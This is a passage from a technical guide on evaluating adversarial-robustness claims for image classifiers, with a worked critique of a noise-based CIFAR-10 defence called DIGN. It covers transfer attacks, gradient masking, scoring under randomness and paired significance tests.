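1. Craft adversarial examples on the teacher and on an unrelated network that is about equally robust.
2. Apply both sets to the distilled student.
3. Apply both sets to a PGD-AT network with the student's design.

If the teacher is a better surrogate in general, its adversarial examples should outperform the unrelated network's by a similar margin on both targets. A larger margin on the student would mean that distillation created a weakness.

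An attack from the teacher should do less damage than AutoAttack, which lowers the accuracy of the AdaAD student above by about 33 points from 85.10% on clean images. The danger is greater for a defender who relies on secret weights and expects transfer attacks to fail almost completely. The teacher could also reduce the number of queries a query attack needs. On undefended networks, Suya and colleagues first tried examples crafted on four surrogates, then ran Square on the images where those had failed. This cut the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117, and the attack succeeded on every image with or without the surrogates.

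## A worked example of judging a new defence

*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports 76.11% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using a network with 6.2 million weights and no extra images. The RobustBench record is 73.71%, from a network almost 60 times as large that was also trained on generated images. Either DIGN is a major advance or the attacks on it missed many adversarial examples. The paper's tables give enough detail to judge which is more likely.

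### What DIGN does

DIGN stands for "divergent gradient response via noise". It adds random noise and small trainable parts to a network that is already robust:

1. Train a WideResNet-28-4 for 200 epochs with TRADES or PGD-AT, then freeze all its weights and batch normalisation statistics. This frozen network is the backbone.
2. Insert a tiny network f, called an adapter, before each activation function. The adapter turns a signal u into ReLU(u + f(u)), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each f starts at zero, so the backbone's predictions don't change at first.
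3. Train only the adapters, using a loss like that of TRADES, while adding Gaussian noise to the images. Its standard deviation is 0.1, or about 25/255, three times the attacker's budget.
4. At test time, add noise once, run the image through a bilateral filter 50 times and classify it once. The filter averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour.

The adapters add about 6% to the number of weights. Ye and colleagues claim that DIGN brings accuracy under attack close to clean accuracy, even if the attacker knows everything except the noise drawn at test time. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for the WideResNet-28-4, averaged over three training runs.

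| Model | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner loss, 100 steps | AutoAttack | L2 PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.37% | 52.90% | 51.20% | 48.96% | 61.19% |
| TRADES | 82.19% | 50.26% | 48.50% | 46.99% | 58.18% |
| Noise and filter | 85.83% | 61.40% | 59.48% | 59.40% | 80.61% |
| DIGN on PGD-AT | 79.99% | 75.90% | 73.97% | 72.49% | 79.76% |
| DIGN on TRADES | 82.31% | 79.57% | 78.26% | 76.11% | 82.22% |

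The third row is their reproduction of an earlier defence from *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026), with one million generated training images.

### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

DIGN trained for longer than the baselines, which had 200 epochs. It starts from a backbone already trained for 200 epochs, then trains the adapters for up to 200 more and refines them for 20. Its training attack also averages gradients over four noise draws at every step, so the whole procedure takes roughly five times as much computation as TRADES. But extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, because adapters trained without noise scored only 45.45% under AutoAttack, slightly less than the backbone without adapters.

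**Checkpoint selection** slightly favoured the baselines. Ye and colleagues reported each baseline at its best epoch on 1,000 validation images, but built DIGN on the last epoch. They took the validation images from the official test set and used the other 9,000 for the final results, so no image was used for both selection and scoring.

**Tuning** favoured DIGN. Ye and colleagues tried 44 filter settings and several noise levels, but only one trade-off weight for TRADES. They don't mention weight averaging or state the weight decay, the setting that mattered most in Pang and colleagues' tests. The PGD-AT baseline on the wider network, WideResNet-28-10, looks weak because it scores 44.56%, below the narrower network's 48.96%, while a well-tuned WideResNet-34-10 reaches about 52%. A better baseline would probably reduce DIGN's lead on the wider network from 31 points to about 24.

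**A distilled baseline** is missing. Lee and Chung's best ResNet-18 student scored 53.45%, so including one would raise the bar by a few points.

Ye and colleagues also don't test noise and the filter together on the TRADES backbone without adapters. Noise alone lowers the backbone's AutoAttack score to 39.04%. Adding trained adapters raises it to 69.99%, and adding the filter then raises it to 76.11%. Without that test, readers can't tell how much of the gain depends on the adapters.

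These flaws would matter a great deal for a two-point improvement, but they can't account for a 27-point lead over PGD-AT. The claim therefore depends almost entirely on whether the attacks worked.

### Why the PGD and AutoAttack figures differ

DIGN scores 3.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, but this gap does not measure how much stronger AutoAttack is, because the two scores are calculated differently. For PGD, Ye and colleagues hold each attacked image fixed, classify it 16 times with fresh noise and average the results, so an image that DIGN gets right 12 times counts as 0.75. For AutoAttack, they report the program's cumulative decisions, which count an image as correct only if DIGN gets it right under every attack.

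Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, show why this matters: an image that a model gets right with probability p survives N draws with probability $p^N$. Two models with the same average accuracy can therefore score very differently:

| Model | Average | Right in 3 draws | Right in 16 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 80% of images | 80% | 80% | 80% |
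| Right 80% of the time on every image | 80% | 51.2% | 2.8% |

Ordinary PGD-AT and TRADES networks always give the same answer to the same image, so both ways of counting give the same result for them. DIGN may lie anywhere between the two rows. Ye and colleagues could settle this by using the draws they already have to report the share of images that DIGN gets right all 16 times.

Judging a random model on a single draw can also make an attack look weaker than it is, because the program may keep an image that fooled the model by luck instead of one that fools it more often. In *AutoAttackFix*, Liu, Liu and colleagues changed AutoAttack to judge each candidate on 20 draws, and its success rate rose by up to 10 points. Croce and Hein scored random defences by their average accuracy over five runs, so DIGN's cumulative score isn't directly comparable with theirs either.

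The attacks differed as well, and DIGN faced the easier one. It was tested against the untargeted version of APGD-DLR, while the baselines were tested against the targeted version. In Croce and Hein's tests, the untargeted version left accuracy 0.9 points higher on TRADES, 2.3 points higher on early-stopped PGD-AT and 12.5 points higher on one other defence.

### Whether the attacks worked

In the L2 column, the attack has essentially no effect on DIGN, which is a warning sign. It lowers the accuracy of the TRADES backbone by 24 points but that of DIGN by only 0.09. On Tiny-ImageNet, DIGN is slightly more accurate under the attack (42.32%) than without it (42.30%).

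Ye and colleagues compared DIGN's image gradients across noise draws, with the filter off, and found an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.020. Two random directions in the space of 3,072 colour values would average about 0.014, so gradients from different draws are almost unrelated. Ye and colleagues attribute DIGN's robustness to this, since the attacker has to choose one perturbation that works for all draws.

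It also makes the average gradient very hard to estimate. If μ is the true average and V the variance of the gradients around it, an average over K draws has a squared error, relative to the signal, of

$$\frac{V}{K\,\|\mu\|^2}.$$

The average signed cosine was 0.00095. If the gradients have similar lengths, this is roughly the share of their squared length that comes from the mean gradient $\mu$, so $V/\|\mu\|^2$ is about 1,050. When the attacker averages the 20 draws used on CIFAR-10, the squared error is about 50 times the squared signal. The attacker would need about a thousand draws per step to make the two equal.

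Without the filter, DIGN's accuracy kept falling as the number of draws rose, from 74.90% with 5 to 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30. With the filter, it levelled off near 80%. The filtered model may be robust, but the curve would also level off if the model's gradients were useless, and Ye and colleagues don't report gradient similarity with the filter on.

DIGN's scores may therefore be high because its average loss really is flat around each image, which would make its robustness genuine, or because it only masks its gradients. A transfer attack from a separate surrogate could show which explanation is right, but Ye and colleagues did not run one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes another random defence, does include a transfer test from a ResNet-50, and warns that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the defence's scores.

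The obvious surrogate is DIGN's own frozen backbone. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) ran this test on a similar design in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They placed a small trainable network in front of a frozen classifier and trained only the small network on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch. They also built a defence that picks one of three such models at random for each prediction. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy with adversarially trained backbones.

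| Attack | Single model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 82.6% | 82.2% |
| The same, then Square | 60.8% | 80.2% |
| Transfer from the bare backbone | 43.6% | 45.2% |

The random version seemed to have 80% robust accuracy, but adversarial examples generated on the bare backbone cut this to 45%. DIGN might lose less accuracy because its adapters sit throughout the network and change whether ReLU lets a signal through in about 18% of cases, which makes the backbone a less exact substitute for the full model. The same test is still needed to check this.

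Ye and colleagues ran two further attacks. Square left DIGN at 75.69%, but it also barely affected the random version in the table above. The other attack, which left DIGN at 75.81%, turns the noise off while it searches and uses BPDA to get gradients through the filter. It amounts to a transfer attack from a noise-free copy of DIGN. However, it takes only 20 steps from a single start, and Ye and colleagues don't report how often it fools the noise-free copy. If it fails there too, its failure on DIGN is only weak evidence that DIGN is robust.

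A tailored attack has done much better before. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested a defence that applies random changes to each image. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.13% under AutoAttack with averaging, 33.83% under their simple baseline attack and 29.91% under their own tailored attack.

Another useful test is to fix the noise and let the attacker know it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this to defences that add noise and then remove it with a diffusion model, and they lost most of their robustness. Lucas and colleagues had found that one of them, DiffPure, kept 67% accuracy under attack with fixed noise, compared with 88% with fresh noise. But Liu and colleagues reduced DiffPure to 55.96% even with fresh noise, so the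 earlier attack was probably too weak to show how much DiffPure's robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the noise.

For DIGN, the closest result comes from removing the noise and using no filter. Accuracy under AutoAttack is then 37.38%, almost ten points below the bare backbone. A fixed noise draw would be a fairer test because the adapters were never trained on noise-free images, although clean accuracy without the noise is still 81.90%. The result suggests that DIGN's gain depends on the attacker being unable to predict the noise.

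Nobody has shown that DIGN is broken. But its 76.11% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, measured with attacks for which a useful direction was probably hard to find. It shouldn't count as a record until it holds up against adversarial examples made on DIGN's backbone and attacks that use far more noise draws.

### Standard errors and paired tests

Test images are a sample, so every accuracy has a sampling error. For an accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

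$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points on 10,000 images and 1.6 points on 1,000. If two models are tested on separate samples of 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} \approx 0.7$ points, so a lead must be at least about 1.4 points to be significant at the 95% level.

The formula can also be used to check published intervals. Boytsov and colleagues report 80.2% ± 3.5 points on 500 images and label it a 99% interval. The formula gives ± 3.5 points for a 95% interval and ± 4.6 for a 99% interval, so the label is probably wrong, though the difference hardly matters when the drop is 35 points.

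Most comparisons use the same images for both models, and a paired test takes advantage of this. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which model is better. Let b be the number that only the new defence gets right, and c the number that only the baseline gets right. McNemar's test computes

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. Suppose a defence scores 51% and its baseline 50% on the same 10,000 images, with b = 600 and c = 500. Then z is 3.0, which is strong evidence of a difference. Treating the samples as independent would give only 1.4. For a random defence, a researcher can instead take each image's share of correct draws, subtract the baseline's result on that image, and compute the standard error of the average difference.

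The paired test compares two particular trained networks, but a claim about a training method has to hold across training runs. Testing on more images does not reduce the variation between runs, which was large for some methods in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

In the example above, the paired standard error is 0.33 points. Suppose scores also vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, about what Ye and colleagues found for TRADES and DIGN. With three runs of each method, seed variation adds a standard error of $\sqrt{2\times0.4^2/3} \approx 0.33$ points. The combined standard error is $\sqrt{0.33^2+0.33^2} \approx 0.47$ points, so the one-point lead is only 2.1 standard errors. With one run of each method, it would be 1.5. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread between seeds, so supporting a one-point lead takes more runs.

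DIGN's lead easily passes these tests. Even if DIGN and TRADES disagreed on as many of the 9,000 images as their scores allow, z would be above 31. But a tiny standard error shows only that the measurement is repeatable, and a failed attack also gives repeatable results.

### A results table for a defence paper

A defence paper should report results for all the models below on the same images, with at least three training runs of each. The table cells show which results would undermine the claim. D is the full defence's score in the same column, and "≥ D" means at least as high, allowing for error. The percentages are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, trained without extra images. A paper on a deterministic defence can leave out the row on fixed noise.

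| Model | Clean | PGD, two losses | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack | Transfer, worst surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Far below 82% | ≥ D | ≥ D, or far below 48% | ≥ D | ≥ D |
| TRADES | Far below 80% | ≥ D | ≥ D, or far below 50% | ≥ D | ≥ D |
| Distilled student | Above D, with equal robustness | ≥ D | ≥ D | ≥ D | ≥ D |
| Defence without its new part | Above D by more than the robust gain | ≥ D | ≥ D | ≥ D | ≥ D |
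| Defence with fixed, known noise | Clearly different from D, which suggests a coding error | Below the row above | Below the row above | Below the row above | Below the row above |
| Full defence | Much lower when each image must survive 16 draws | Above 10% at ε = 0.5, or still falling with more steps | Still falling with more noise draws | No higher than the best baseline | Below its white-box scores |
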